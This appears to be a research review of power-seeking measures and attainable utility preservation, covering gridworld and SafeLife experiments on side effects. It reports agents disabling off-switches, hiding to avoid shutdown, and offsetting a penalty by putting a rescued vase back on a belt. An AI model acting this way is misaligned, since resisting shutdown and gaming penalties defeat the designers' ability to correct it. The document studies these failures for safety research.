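When each state's reward is drawn independently at random, every state counts as a separate option, however much it resembles others. Suppose a robot must choose between two gates. The first leads to two quite different places to stay, a loading bay and a paint shop. The second leads to a yard with seven parking spots that differ only in the number painted on the ground. The first gate scores 0.667 and the second 0.875 by the n/(n + 1) rule for independent uniform rewards.

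If every goal gives the seven spots the same reward, the robot gains nothing from being able to choose among them, and the yard scores 0.5. If the spots share only part of their reward, the score depends on how much they share. Suppose a spot's reward is a weighted sum of two uniform random numbers, one common to the whole yard, with weight 1 − w, and one specific to the spot, with weight w. The yard then scores 0.5 + 0.375w, which beats the bay and the paint shop only if w is above 0.44.

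Goals that each reward a single state make the problem worse. If the nine places are equally likely to be the rewarded one, the yard scores 7/9 and the other gate 2/9. Painting more lines on the ground would raise the yard's score, since every new spot would count as an option.

Thorstad uses duplication to pose a dilemma for the permutation theorem. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can enter either of two rooms or a single shutdown state. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in either room, so most relabelings favour entering it.

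If Turner and colleagues accept this result, designers can easily make an agent harmless, and the threat that the theorem was supposed to reveal would not last. Turner and colleagues could instead answer that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the sheep-counting states are and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but points out that it abandons counting states. It would then no longer matter that shutdown is one state among many, which is the theorem's basis for expecting agents to avoid it.

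The second answer is better for a measure of retained options, because designers can give similar states similar rewards. But the permutation theorem then helps little. In the two-gate example, the sensible distribution gives all seven spots one shared uniform random reward, while the bay and the paint shop each have their own. Relabeling the nine places changes which seven share a reward, and there are 36 possible sets of seven.

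| Places that share one reward | Relabelings | Yard | Bay and paint shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven spots | 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Six spots and one other place | 14 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Five spots and both other places | 21 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The yard wins under 21 relabelings, ties under 14 and loses under one, as the theorem allows. That last one is the distribution the designers had good reason to use. The others don't reflect what the designers know about the places. For instance, some treat a paint shop as interchangeable with five of the parking spots but not the remaining two.

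### Goals with larger rewards

An average over goals also depends on the units of each goal's reward. Suppose there are ten equally likely goals, and a robot must settle permanently in one of two rooms. The first room satisfies nine of the goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 per step. The second satisfies only the tenth goal, which gives 100 per step. The first room has a POWER of 0.9 and the second has a POWER of 10, even though the second satisfies only one goal.

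Multiplying all of a goal's rewards by 100 doesn't change which policies are optimal for that goal, but it has the same effect on the score as making the goal 100 times as likely relative to the others. Similarly, in Kreps's formula for the value of a menu, multiplying the utilities for one taste by 100 and dividing its weight by 100 leaves the value of every menu unchanged. Adding a constant to all of a goal's rewards changes the POWER of every state by the same amount, so the ranking of states stays the same.

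Designers can rescale every goal so that its lowest reward is 0 and its highest is 1. In the example, this reduces the second room's POWER to 0.1. But rescaling can also hide losses. A goal might give a reward of 1 while the lathe works, 0 while it is broken, and 100 in some state that the robot has almost no chance of reaching. After rescaling, a working lathe is worth only 0.01 per step, so breaking it barely affects the average.

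Even with all rewards on the same scale, an action that leads to a state with higher POWER can be the worse choice for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example with uniform random rewards and γ = 1, in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of the goals. This is possible because POWER is a mean, so a large gain for a minority of goals can outweigh a small loss for the majority.

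### States that record the whole history

So far, a state of the workshop has consisted of the robot's position and the condition of the lathe. A designer could instead let each state contain a full record of the robot's past actions. Different sequences of actions would then always lead to different states, so the robot's possible futures would form a tree whose branches never rejoin. Suppose the robot always has the same number of actions, and every record has an independent random reward from the same distribution. The tree of futures from each record then has the same shape and the same distribution of rewards, so POWER is the same in every state.

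Under this description, breaking the lathe does not change the score. The robot can still press the start button, and even though the lathe no longer turns, the record ending with that press is a new state with its own random reward. The score can change only if the tree stops branching evenly, for example because someone switches the robot off and its actions no longer make a difference.

A critic of POWER raised this problem with Turner, using the example of a sales chatbot whose state is all the text written so far. If the text can keep growing after the customer closes the browser window, POWER is constant. The critic added that designers could turn any MDP into such a tree by logging the agent's actions in the state, without changing what the agent can do in the world. Turner replied that the description of states and actions determines which reward functions can be expressed, and that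 the theory should reflect this. In the chatbot's tree, goals can reward any text, and nothing the chatbot writes limits what it can write next. No branch is more useful than another for goals in general, so Turner regards the constant score as correct.

Turner's reply is mathematically sound, but it means that choosing how to describe states partly means choosing goals. If every goal depends only on where the robot is and whether the lathe works, the attainable utilities in the tree, where states include the action log, are the same as in the original workshop, and breaking the lathe is again a loss. The loss disappears only when goals can also reward differences between records that nobody cares about.

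### How economists rank menus

Economists who rank menus face the same choice between counting items and asking what people might want from them. Kreps's theorem starts from a person's ranking of menus and works back to possible tastes. It assumes that a menu is never worse than a part of it, and that if adding some items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger menu that includes the first brings none either. For example, someone who sees no use for a second hammer in a toolbox with one hammer should see no use for it when the toolbox also holds a saw. If a ranking of the menus from a finite set of items satisfies both assumptions, it can be reproduced by choosing a suitable list of tastes and scoring each menu by the sum of its best outcomes under those tastes.

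Average attainable utility works in the opposite direction, since the designers choose the goals first and the ranking of states follows from them. Kreps's theorem therefore supports the form of the score, a sum of best outcomes, for someone unsure of their future purposes. It doesn't support any particular list of goals, and it doesn't even identify a unique list for a given person, because of the trade-off between weights and scales described above.

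Nehring (1999) extended the theorem to choices in which uncertain events determine which menu a person receives, much as chance can determine which state an agent reaches. The key axiom is a preference for more opportunities in expectation. Gorno (2016), in *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings*, relaxed both of Kreps's assumptions and still obtained a sum over tastes. This allows for people who want to commit themselves by removing an option, such as a smoker who would rather have no cigarettes in the house. Average attainable utility can't represent that wish, because it averages the maximum utility for each goal, so an extra option never lowers the score.

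Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, tried to rank menus without using anyone's preferences. They proposed three axioms:

- All menus with a single item offer the same freedom of choice.
- A menu of two items offers more freedom than either item alone.
- Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change how they compare.

The only ranking that satisfies all three axioms orders menus by their number of items. Any two single-item menus rank equally by the first axiom. They still rank equally when the same item is added to both, by the third axiom, and repeating this step shows that any two menus of the same size rank equally. The second and third axioms together imply that an extra item always adds freedom, so a larger menu always ranks higher.

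POWER gives the same ranking as counting when an agent can choose in one step among n lasting outcomes with independent uniform rewards, because its score, n/(n + 1), depends only on n and rises with it. The parking spots are therefore a problem for both measures, even though POWER's random goals may seem to take possible purposes into account.

A standard objection to the third axiom is that it ignores how similar the options are. A commuter who can travel only by train and one who can travel only in a blue car have equal freedom. If both also get the use of a red car, the axiom implies that their freedom is still equal, even though the first can now choose between a train and a car and the second only between two colours of car. In *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice* (2000), Pattanaik and Xu responded by adding information about which options are similar. Their revised rule divides each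 menu into the fewest possible groups of mutually similar options and counts the groups.

By this rule, seven interchangeable parking spots count as one option. If the spots are in a row and only neighbours count as similar, they form at least four groups, so the result depends on how the rule's user defines similarity. A goal distribution can also treat states as similar by giving them shared rewards, and the similarity can be partial, as with the weight w above. Both methods require someone to judge which differences matter.

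### Whether the measure can be neutral about values

Those judgments depend on what people want. A delivery driver may see all seven spots as interchangeable, while a wheelchair user may need the one nearest the door. This casts doubt on the hope that a measure of retained options could be useful without building in human values.

The doubt is greatest when the state describes the world in full physical detail. Most differences between such states concern the positions of air molecules and the flow of heat. Random goals would mostly reward particular arrangements of air, and breaking a lathe would hardly change the agent's ability to achieve them. Designers could limit what the agent perceives so that it can't distinguish states that differ only in the air. But sensors that can't register air molecules may also miss a poisonous gas. So choosing which features to include is partly a judgment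 about what matters to people. The measure may not have to be neutral, however. It would still be useful if it were easier to design than a complete account of human values, and a broad sample of things people care about might be enough.

Turner conjectured in 2018 that the content of the goals hardly matters, because power is useful for goals of all kinds. An agent that someone has switched off can do little for any goal, whether it concerns air molecules or table legs, while an agent that controls a factory can do more for many goals. Turner compares two imaginary events. In the first, a distant shell of the universe that nobody can ever reach rotates by 180 degrees. Every previously reachable state is now out of reach, because each included the shell in its old position, but nobody becomes less able to get what they want. In the second, the planet is ruined except for what you need to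 survive, which takes away most of what you could have done.

The common-currency argument is most convincing for large changes in an agent's general abilities. Tarsney proves that if a situation widens the available range of probabilities in every direction, a random agent will almost certainly prefer it, and suggests that extra money, energy or computing power might have roughly this effect. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would be at least as well placed to achieve every goal as it would be in any other situation, and an agent that came close to this ability would be nearly as well placed. Smaller changes can be better for some goals and worse for others, as with ruling out one outcome or raising the probability of another.

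The argument is weakest for damage that does not affect the agent's abilities, such as the loss of the photograph on the workshop owner's desk. The score can reflect such a loss only if the designers included the photograph in the state description and gave enough weight to goals that depend on it.

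## Penalizing changes in attainable utility: the gridworld experiments

Random goals have nothing to do with what people value, so it is partly an empirical question whether an agent that preserves its ability to pursue them will also leave valuable things alone. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues tested this in five gridworlds, small worlds of square cells where an agent moves one cell at a time.

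### The AUP formula

AUP replaces the reward for the task with a new one. For taking action a in state s, the agent receives

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

R is the primary reward function, the task as the designers specified it. The penalty compares the action with the no-op, written ∅. For each auxiliary goal Rᵢ, it takes the difference between the two Q-values and ignores the sign, then adds up the results:

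PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_Rᵢ(s, a) − Q_Rᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent never pursues the auxiliary goals. Their Q-values only describe how well it could do if it switched to one of them at the next step.

The scale is the total attainable utility that remains if the agent does nothing for a step:

SCALE(s) = Σ Q_Rᵢ(s, ∅).

Dividing by the scale expresses the change as a share of what the agent could already attain, so a similar λ works whether the Q-values are large or small. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by 100 therefore leaves the scaled penalty unchanged, but adding a constant to every reward changes it, because the constant increases the scale but not the penalty being divided. Turner and colleagues prove that using the penalty for some mild action as the scale removes this dependence.

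The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. With λ = 0, the agent optimizes only the primary reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that λ loosely expresses how wrong the designers believe the primary reward may be.

Suppose the workshop robot is in the bay and could break the lathe by throwing a part at it. The Q-values below use γ = 0.9 and the same four goals as before.

| Goal | No-op | Throw a part | Size of change |
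|---|---|---|---|
| Robot is in the bay | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Robot is working at the lathe | 7.29 | 0 | 7.29 |
| Robot is sweeping the far corner | 6.56 | 6.56 | 0 |
| Lathe is broken | 8.1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 31.95 | | 8.19 |

The scaled penalty for breaking the lathe is 8.19/31.95, or 0.256. Harmless movement is also penalized. A step towards the far corner and away from the lathe brings one goal closer and puts two further off, for a scaled penalty of 0.074, more than a quarter of the penalty for breaking the lathe. At γ = 0.996, the default in the experiments, the penalty is 0.250 for breaking the lathe and only 0.003 for the step. Turner and colleagues got their best results in the Options gridworld at about this value. Performance fell when γ was closer to 1 because the agent needed more experience to learn the Q-values.

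The agent learns these values by Q-learning. After each step, it moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the reward it received plus γ times the value of the best next action. It does this for all auxiliary goals and for R_AUP at the same time. Turner and colleagues prove that all the estimates converge under the usual conditions for Q-learning in a finite MDP.

### Why the agent never finishes when λ exceeds 1

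In four of the five gridworlds, the agent earns a primary reward of 1 for reaching a goal cell, which also ends the episode. By the convention described earlier, all its auxiliary Q-values are zero from then on. The penalty for the final step is therefore Σ |0 − Q_Rᵢ(s, ∅)|, which is the same sum as the scale. Their ratio is 1, and the agent receives

R_AUP = 1 − λ.

If λ is above 1, the reward for finishing is negative. Waiting has no penalty and earns 0, so the agent never finishes. With the default λ of 0.67, finishing still earns 0.33.

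Since the auxiliary rewards are never negative, the penalty for losing attainable utility is at most λ. The agent therefore receives the same penalty for completing the task as it would for being destroyed.

The limit at 1 also suggests a way to choose λ. Designers can start with a value so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. This reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough, because values of λ that are too small allow side effects. Turner said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that he expected competition to undermine such a procedure for very capable systems, because if many firms each decide how much impact to allow, some will probably allow too much.

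### Three baselines

The formula compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Other baselines are possible, and Krakovna and colleagues had already separated the choice of baseline from the choice of deviation measure.

The simplest baseline is the starting state. The penalty then applies to any change from that state, even one the agent didn't cause, so the agent has a reason to stop events that would have happened anyway. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish. With a starting-state baseline, agents took the sushi off the belt, whether the penalty used relative reachability or attainable utility.

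The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. Since the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. In the baseline the vase would be broken, so the agent is penalized at every step while the vase is whole. It can collect its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt to end the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, and they observed it in every version that penalized absolute changes from this baseline. Undiscounted relative reachability avoided it when it penalized only decreases, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and so had no penalty.

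AUP uses the stepwise inaction baseline, so at every step it compares acting now with not acting now. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, and has no later penalty to avoid. This baseline also gives the agent no reason to resist its designers' reaction to something it has done, because that reaction becomes part of what would happen by default.

The stepwise baseline works badly when doing nothing is dangerous. A car on a winding road, for example, will crash if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving the car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in it, since the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway. Turner's essay *Attainable Utility Preservation* mentions the opposite problem, that the agent would receive a penalty at every step for not crashing. Following the road would be a better default, but Krakovna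 and colleagues note that such defaults are hard to define without reference to the task. On AXRP, Turner suggested that a good default keeps the agent able to pursue whatever true goal it may later receive, but he doubted that this fully explained why the no-op works.

### Why gains count as well as losses

Penalizing an agent for becoming more capable may seem odd. According to the same essay, there was no clear principled reason for AUP to do this in 2018, although it seemed to work.

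*Conservative Agency* justifies penalizing gains as well as losses in attainable utility by the need to keep the agent correctable. For a correction to succeed, the agent must be able to pursue the new goal, and the designers must be able to give it that goal. Suppose an agent predicts that someone will switch it off if it does nothing. It could hide in the factory instead, which would increase its attainable utility for almost every goal compared with being off. A penalty for losses alone would not apply to this increase, while AUP penalizes it heavily. AUP also discourages the agent from switching itself off when nobody else was about to, since that would reduce its attainable utility compared with doing nothing.

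The disadvantage is that the penalty also applies to welcome improvements. Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalizing all differences can hinder desirable change more than penalizing only decreases does.

### Five gridworlds with a hidden penalty

In each world, the agent can move up, down, left or right, or do nothing.

| World | Task | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Reach a goal cell with a crate in the way | Pushing the crate into a corner, where it is stuck |
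| Damage | Reach a goal cell while a human paces back and forth | Bumping into the human, who disappears |
| Correction | Reach a goal cell before an automatic shutdown | Disabling the off-switch |
| Offset | Rescue a vase from a conveyor belt | Putting the vase back on the belt |
| Interference | Reach a goal cell while a pallet moves towards a human | Stopping the pallet |

An episode lasts at most 20 steps. In Correction, it ends early unless the agent disables the off-switch within the first two steps. The agent observes only the reward for its task, but Turner and colleagues subtract 2 from its performance score if it causes the side effect. An agent therefore scores 1 if it completes the task without the side effect, −1 if it completes the task with it, and 0 if it does nothing. In Correction, the agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best possible score is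 0.

By default, Turner and colleagues drew 30 auxiliary goals for each trial, with each goal's rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The simplest version of AUP is "model-free", meaning it learns from experience without a model of the world. It trained for 6,000 episodes, moving at random in the first 4,000 and mostly following its current estimates in the rest. The full version uses the Q-values the model-free agent learned, but it also has a perfect model of the world and plans nine steps ahead.

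### Which versions passed

The full version of AUP got the best possible outcome in all five worlds. An agent without a penalty failed three, where it pushed the crate into the corner, bumped into the human and disabled the off-switch. It passed Offset and Interference because the task alone gives it no reason to put the vase back or stop the pallet. Those two worlds test whether a penalty itself causes bad behaviour.

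Turner and colleagues then changed one design choice at a time. With the starting-state baseline, the agent stopped the pallet and disabled the off-switch. With the inaction baseline, it failed only Offset, where it rescued the vase and then put it back. With a penalty on decreases alone, it failed only Correction, because avoiding shutdown doesn't decrease any auxiliary Q-value. The model-free version also failed only Correction, for a reason explained below.

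Relative reachability failed both Correction and Offset. Turner and colleagues tested it with its original design, which used the inaction baseline and penalized only decreases, so it combined the choices that had made AUP fail those worlds. They expect it would pass all five worlds with the stepwise baseline and absolute changes. Krakovna and colleagues' experiments partly support this. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability did well in their sushi, vase and crate worlds, as did attainable utility. They had no results for the off-switch with that baseline.

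The full version's success is therefore stronger evidence for its baseline and its treatment of gains than for random goals. Goals that each reward a single state might have done equally well. The clearest advantage of random goals here is computational, since AUP needs only one Q-function per auxiliary goal, while relative reachability requires the reachability of every state from every other.

The two groups also got different results for agents with a starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues found that these agents left the off-switch alone, while Turner and colleagues found that they disabled it. The weight of the penalty may explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues tuned the weight separately for each penalty and world, whereas Turner and colleagues' agent left the switch alone only when the weight λ was above 1. At such weights, reaching the goal is no longer worthwhile,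 so the agent has no reason to keep itself running.

Even the full version's acceptance of shutdown depends on λ. If disabling the switch is penalized about as much as losing all attainable utility, the agent loses roughly λ for disabling it and another λ for finishing. This leaves 1 − 2λ, which is −0.34 at the default setting. Disabling the switch would be worthwhile for the agent at λ = 0.4, or at the default setting if the task's reward were 10 instead of 1. On AXRP, Turner claimed only that AUP helps with off-switches in fairly narrow senses. It doesn't stop an agent from manipulating people, except where manipulation is a way to gain power, and Turner would not call a sufficiently capable AUP agent "corrigible", meaning open to correction.

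### Delayed effects

The model-free agent fails Correction because it has two steps in which to disable the switch but compares disabling it with the no-op only one step ahead. The Q-value for disabling the switch now is the value of doing so and then pursuing an auxiliary goal as well as possible. The Q-value for the no-op is the value of waiting one step and then pursuing that goal as well as possible, which usually includes disabling the switch at the last moment. The two values are therefore almost equal.

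Turner and colleagues calculate the difference for a single auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on. At γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Waiting one step reduces this by at most 1, so the penalty is at most 1. If the agent compared disabling the switch with being off, the penalty would be 250.

The full version solves this with inaction rollouts. The agent uses its model to simulate taking the action and then doing nothing for several steps, and also to simulate doing nothing throughout. It then compares the auxiliary Q-values at the end of the two simulations. In Correction, the agent is still running at the end of the first simulation but has shut down in the second, so the penalty is large. Turner and colleagues report that the exact length of the rollouts made no difference as long as they were long enough to include the relevant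 events.

A comparison at a single later moment still misses anything that happens afterwards, so Krakovna and colleagues take a discounted average of the attainable utilities along the whole rollout. However, the recursive formula they use to compute it assumes a deterministic world.

Rollouts don't remove every problem with delayed effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A rollout predicts the broken vase, so the agent is penalized for opening the door even if it plans to close it. Once the door is open, the stepwise baseline includes the broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Turner added on AXRP that closing the door would add a further penalty, because it changes the agent's attainable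 utilities compared with letting the vase break.

Krakovna and colleagues recommend running the baseline from the start of the episode instead. In that comparison the door is closed and the vase is whole, so the agent has a reason to close the door. But this is the inaction baseline, which gave agents a reason to put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Both agents are undoing an effect of their own actions, but only the agent that closes the door should do so. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested that a designer could tell the cases apart by distinguishing effects that come about through people from those caused by wind, or effects of the task itself from effects of steps taken along the way. Turner expected both approaches to be messy and vulnerable to edge cases.

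### Whether attainable utilities are correlated

Turner and colleagues also varied the number of auxiliary goals for the model-free agent and found that five were enough. Turner's essay adds that small samples hurt performance most in Options, which had considerably more states than the other worlds. The random goals contained no information about crates or humans. Turner and colleagues argue that if attainable utilities for different goals were unrelated, it would take an enormous number of random goals to find one that resembled "don't have side effects". They take the success with five as evidence that attainable utilities are correlated across goals.

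The result shows that no goal has to resemble the correct one. But in such small worlds, this takes only a weak kind of correlation. Suppose that pushing the crate into the corner leaves the agent with a tenth of the states it could otherwise reach. With independent uniform rewards, nine out of ten goals lose their best state, and the chance that the best states for five random goals all remain reachable is 1 in 100,000. If half the states remain, the chance is 1 in 32. The goals are all sensitive to the crate only because the designers included its position in the state description.

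The size of the world also determines whether the penalty is large enough to change the agent's behaviour. Suppose a side effect halves the number of reachable states, and γ is so close to 1 that travel time hardly matters. In a world with 40 states, average attainable utility falls by about 2.3 per cent of its maximum, which gives a penalty of about 0.016 at λ = 0.67. Each extra step on the way to the goal delays a reward of 0.33 and lowers its value by only 0.0013, so a detour of several steps to avoid the side effect is worthwhile. In a world with a million states, the same calculation gives a penalty of about 0.0000007, and the agent would not take one extra step to avoid the side effect. The gridworlds are small enough for the penalty to change behaviour. Correction, for example, has about 19 states.

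Each world also contains only one side effect to avoid, which the agent causes by touching something nearby. Turner later added to the essay that he expects AUP to have more trouble with effects far from the agent, which may not change its auxiliary Q-values.

In 2022, Turner and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, again using Options and Damage. They trained AUP with 20 random goals, then drew 1,000 new ones. For each new goal, they let the agent pursue its original task for ten steps, then revealed the new goal and added up the reward it could attain from start to finish. They did the same for an agent without a penalty.

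In Options, AUP did better on 78 per cent of the 1,000 new goals. Its average advantage over all 1,000 was 15.6, where getting the largest possible reward at every step is worth 250. This is good evidence that, in that world, preserving attainable utility for some random goals preserves it for others. In Damage, AUP did better on only 49 per cent, and the median difference was slightly negative. Turner and colleagues write that they are unsure why the two worlds differ.

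Turner and colleagues also scored both agents on the reward function they had in mind as designers, which penalizes the side effect. AUP's advantage was 472 in Options and 495 in Damage. On the exact opposite of that function, it fell behind by only 2 and 20. As with the lathe, an agent that has avoided irreversible damage can still cause it later if that turns out to be the goal. In these two worlds, penalizing the change in average attainable utility instead of the average size of the changes did not alter the agent's behavior.

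The use of random goals may explain the weak result in Damage. While the human paces, the state of the world changes at every step, so the agent can't remain in the state its goal rewards most. Once the human has disappeared, the agent can stay in its preferred cell forever. The free choice had more POWER than the alternating state for the same reason. For many random goals, the best plan may therefore be to remove the human anyway, so an agent that has already done so has lost little. AUP still went around the human, but random goals may give it only a slight reason to do so, which is enough when the detour loses almost no reward.

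## One learned goal in place of many: the SafeLife experiments

The gridworlds had dozens of states and one side effect each. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues applied AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of states and many ways to do damage. An agent could not learn independent random rewards for so many states, so they replaced the set of random goals with a single goal, which a neural network derived from pictures of the game.

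### A game with fragile patterns

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced the game to test whether agents can learn to leave things alone without being given a list of them. The game's grid follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life. At each step, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell dies unless two or three are alive. Some patterns never change, some oscillate and others spread. Many are so fragile that adding or removing a single cell can make the whole pattern die out.

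The agent moves around this grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. It earns points for putting live cells on blue squares in the "append" tasks and for removing red cells in the "prune" tasks. Once it has done enough, it can leave through an exit. The levels also contain green patterns, which matter to the designers but don't affect the reward. These often block the agent's way or lie next to cells it has to change, and an agent that optimizes the reward breaks them whenever that saves time. Some levels also have spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random.

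To score the damage, Wainwright and Eckersley compare the board the agent leaves behind with the board that would have resulted if it had never acted. Since some boards never settle, they run both for another 1,000 steps and record how often each square is green. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two records, which is the least work needed to turn one arrangement into the other. Moving a green cell by d squares counts as tanh(d/5) units of work, which is 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five. Adding or removing a cell counts as 1.

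In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh work through a level with seven green cells. The agent places a live cell beside a stable pattern, and the pattern soon dies out, leaving the board at a distance of 4 from the undisturbed board. Dividing this distance by the number of green cells gives a normalized score of 4/7. An agent that destroys every green cell scores 1, but one that makes the green patterns grow can score more than 1, so the measure can rate growth as worse than total destruction. Turner and colleagues measure a similar distance at the end of the episode and, as a rule of thumb, count 4 points for each pattern the agent disturbs.

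Wainwright and Eckersley use this score only for testing, because an agent trained on it could learn to avoid green cells without learning anything about side effects in general. For the same reason, they require any penalty used in training to treat cells of all colours alike. They tried penalizing the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state. This helped somewhat on static boards, but spawners keep changing the board whatever the agent does, and the agent can reduce the penalty by destroying them. They considered AUP and relative reachability promising alternatives, but thought both needed more research before anyone could use them in environments of this size.

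### Why random rewards for each state don't work here

In the gridworlds, the agent learned Q-values for its random goals by visiting the same states repeatedly. In SafeLife, changing a single cell produces a new state, and a random goal would give that state its own unrelated reward. If there were a billion states, a training run of a million steps could visit at most a thousandth of them. A neural network can estimate the values of states it wasn't trained on, but only if they resemble the training states in ways that matter for the reward. When rewards are independent, two boards that differ in one cell are no more likely to have similar rewards than two boards with nothing in common.

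Turner and colleagues therefore concluded that learning these Q-functions would take far too much experience. Relative reachability scales even worse, since a billion states form about a billion billion pairs.

The experiments needed a reward that a network could learn from a small fraction of the states, and that nobody had designed with green patterns in mind. They used an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learns to compress pictures. The first, the encoder, turns a picture into a short code, and the second produces an approximate copy of the picture from the code. Training makes the copies as similar to the originals as possible, so it requires no rewards or labels.

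### From random play to a penalty

The procedure has three stages:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps, divided equally among eight levels. Turner and colleagues shrink the resulting game screens and train the autoencoder on them, with a code that consists of a single number.
2. They use that number as the auxiliary reward. For a million steps, a second network learns its Q-function, which estimates how much of this reward the agent can collect after each possible action.
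3. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, a new agent trains on the task reward minus the AUP penalty. The Q-function no longer changes, while the weight λ rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

The penalty weight λ increases gradually during training because an agent that receives the full penalty from the start may learn to stand still before it learns the task.

Turner and colleagues divided the penalty by the total attainable utility in the gridworlds, but not in SafeLife. The weight of 0.1 is therefore not comparable with the earlier 0.67, and the strength of the penalty depends on the scale of the encoder's output. If the encoder produced numbers twice as large, the penalty would double.

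Suppose the encoder gives higher numbers to screens with more live cells. If the agent breaks a green pattern, the screen has fewer live cells and the agent may be unable to restore them quickly, so its Q-value falls compared with doing nothing. Turner and colleagues didn't establish what the number tracked. An encoder that can keep only one number has to represent whatever differs most between screens. Because the screens came from eight levels, the number could partly reflect the agent's current level, which the agent can't change.

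The Q-function also covers a fairly short period, though an episode can last 1,000 steps. Its discount factor is 0.97, so a reward 23 steps away counts half as much as one now, and a reward 150 steps away counts about 1 per cent as much. At the gridworlds' default of 0.996, a reward loses half its weight only after 173 steps. Turner's dissertation also describes the penalized quantity as an on-policy value, meaning what the trained policy would collect, which may be less than the attainable utility.

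### The random projection and the other conditions

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with four alternatives. The main one used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with only the task reward. The second also had no penalty but used a deep Q-network (DQN). The third, called Naive, used PPO with a penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state, much like Wainwright and Eckersley's penalty.

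The fourth was a version of AUP without an autoencoder. Its auxiliary reward is a random projection of the screen. Each pixel of the shrunken picture gets a random weight between 0 and 1, and the reward is the weighted sum of the pixels' brightness. This is closer to the random goals of the gridworlds, although similar screens have similar rewards. This version is not a clean test of whether the autoencoder matters, because its reported penalty weight is 0.001, while the weight for the encoder's reward rises to 0.1. The two rewards also have different units.

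For each task, the researchers generated four sets of eight levels and trained most kinds of agent 18 times in all. They chose the settings on the append-still-easy task and used them for the others. They tested every agent on the levels it had trained on, so the main comparison doesn't show how well AUP works on unfamiliar levels.

### Results on the four tasks

The table compares AUP with PPO at the end of training, which took six million steps on append-still and five million on the other tasks.

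| Task | Level | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Blue squares to fill, static green patterns | 27.8% | Slightly above PPO's |
| prune-still-easy | Red cells to remove, static green patterns | About 75% | About equal to PPO's |
| append-still | Blue squares to fill, more green patterns | 63% | Below PPO's |
| append-spawn | Blue squares to fill, yellow spawners | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

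AUP reduced side effects on every task, but by very different amounts. It was slower than PPO on append-still, where its average episode lasted about 780 steps compared with 472 for PPO, but on append-spawn it needed only 67 per cent as many steps as PPO.

The Naive penalty is a strong baseline on the three static tasks. Nothing in them changes unless the agent causes it, so a penalty for all changes closely tracks damage to green cells. Naive caused fewer side effects than AUP on prune-still-easy and append-still, and both did well on append-still-easy. But Naive consistently earned less reward than AUP. Turner and colleagues attribute this to Naive penalizing reversible changes, such as pushing a crate aside, which AUP penalizes only lightly.

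On append-spawn, the Naive agent wandered and usually earned no reward. Every new yellow cell added to its penalty, while AUP's stepwise baseline already includes the cells that have appeared. This task is the best evidence that AUP does something a simple penalty on change cannot.

The random projection gave uneven results. On append-still-easy, it did no better than Naive on reward or than the unpenalized DQN on side effects. On prune-still-easy, it was indistinguishable from PPO on both measures, and on append-still it was slightly worse than AUP on both. On append-spawn, it matched AUP's reward and cut PPO's side effects by 48 per cent, although the paper elsewhere lists it with DQN among the agents that did extremely poorly on this task. Turner and colleagues conclude that AUP works, to varying extents, for a wide range of uninformative reward functions. Two kinds of reward are a narrow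 basis for that conclusion, especially since one of them made little difference on most tasks.

A reviewer asked Turner and colleagues whether the task's own reward could serve as the auxiliary reward. When they tried it, reward and side effects were about the same as for PPO. The agent's ability to fill blue squares didn't vary with the damage to green patterns, so penalizing changes in that ability didn't protect the patterns. A useful auxiliary goal doesn't have to be defined in terms of green cells, but breaking them has to affect how well the agent can achieve it.

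### More goals, longer codes and more levels

Turner and colleagues then varied four settings on append-still-easy. They averaged over 15 runs for each setting, on three sets of levels.

| Setting | Values, starting with the default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Number of auxiliary goals | 1, 2, 4, 8 | Poor results with 4 and 8 |
| Numbers in the code | 1, 4, 16, 64 | Side effects mostly rose with longer codes |
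| Number of training levels | 8, 16, 32, unlimited | Side effects tended to rise |
| Final penalty weight λ | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 | More cautious at 0.5, motionless at higher values |

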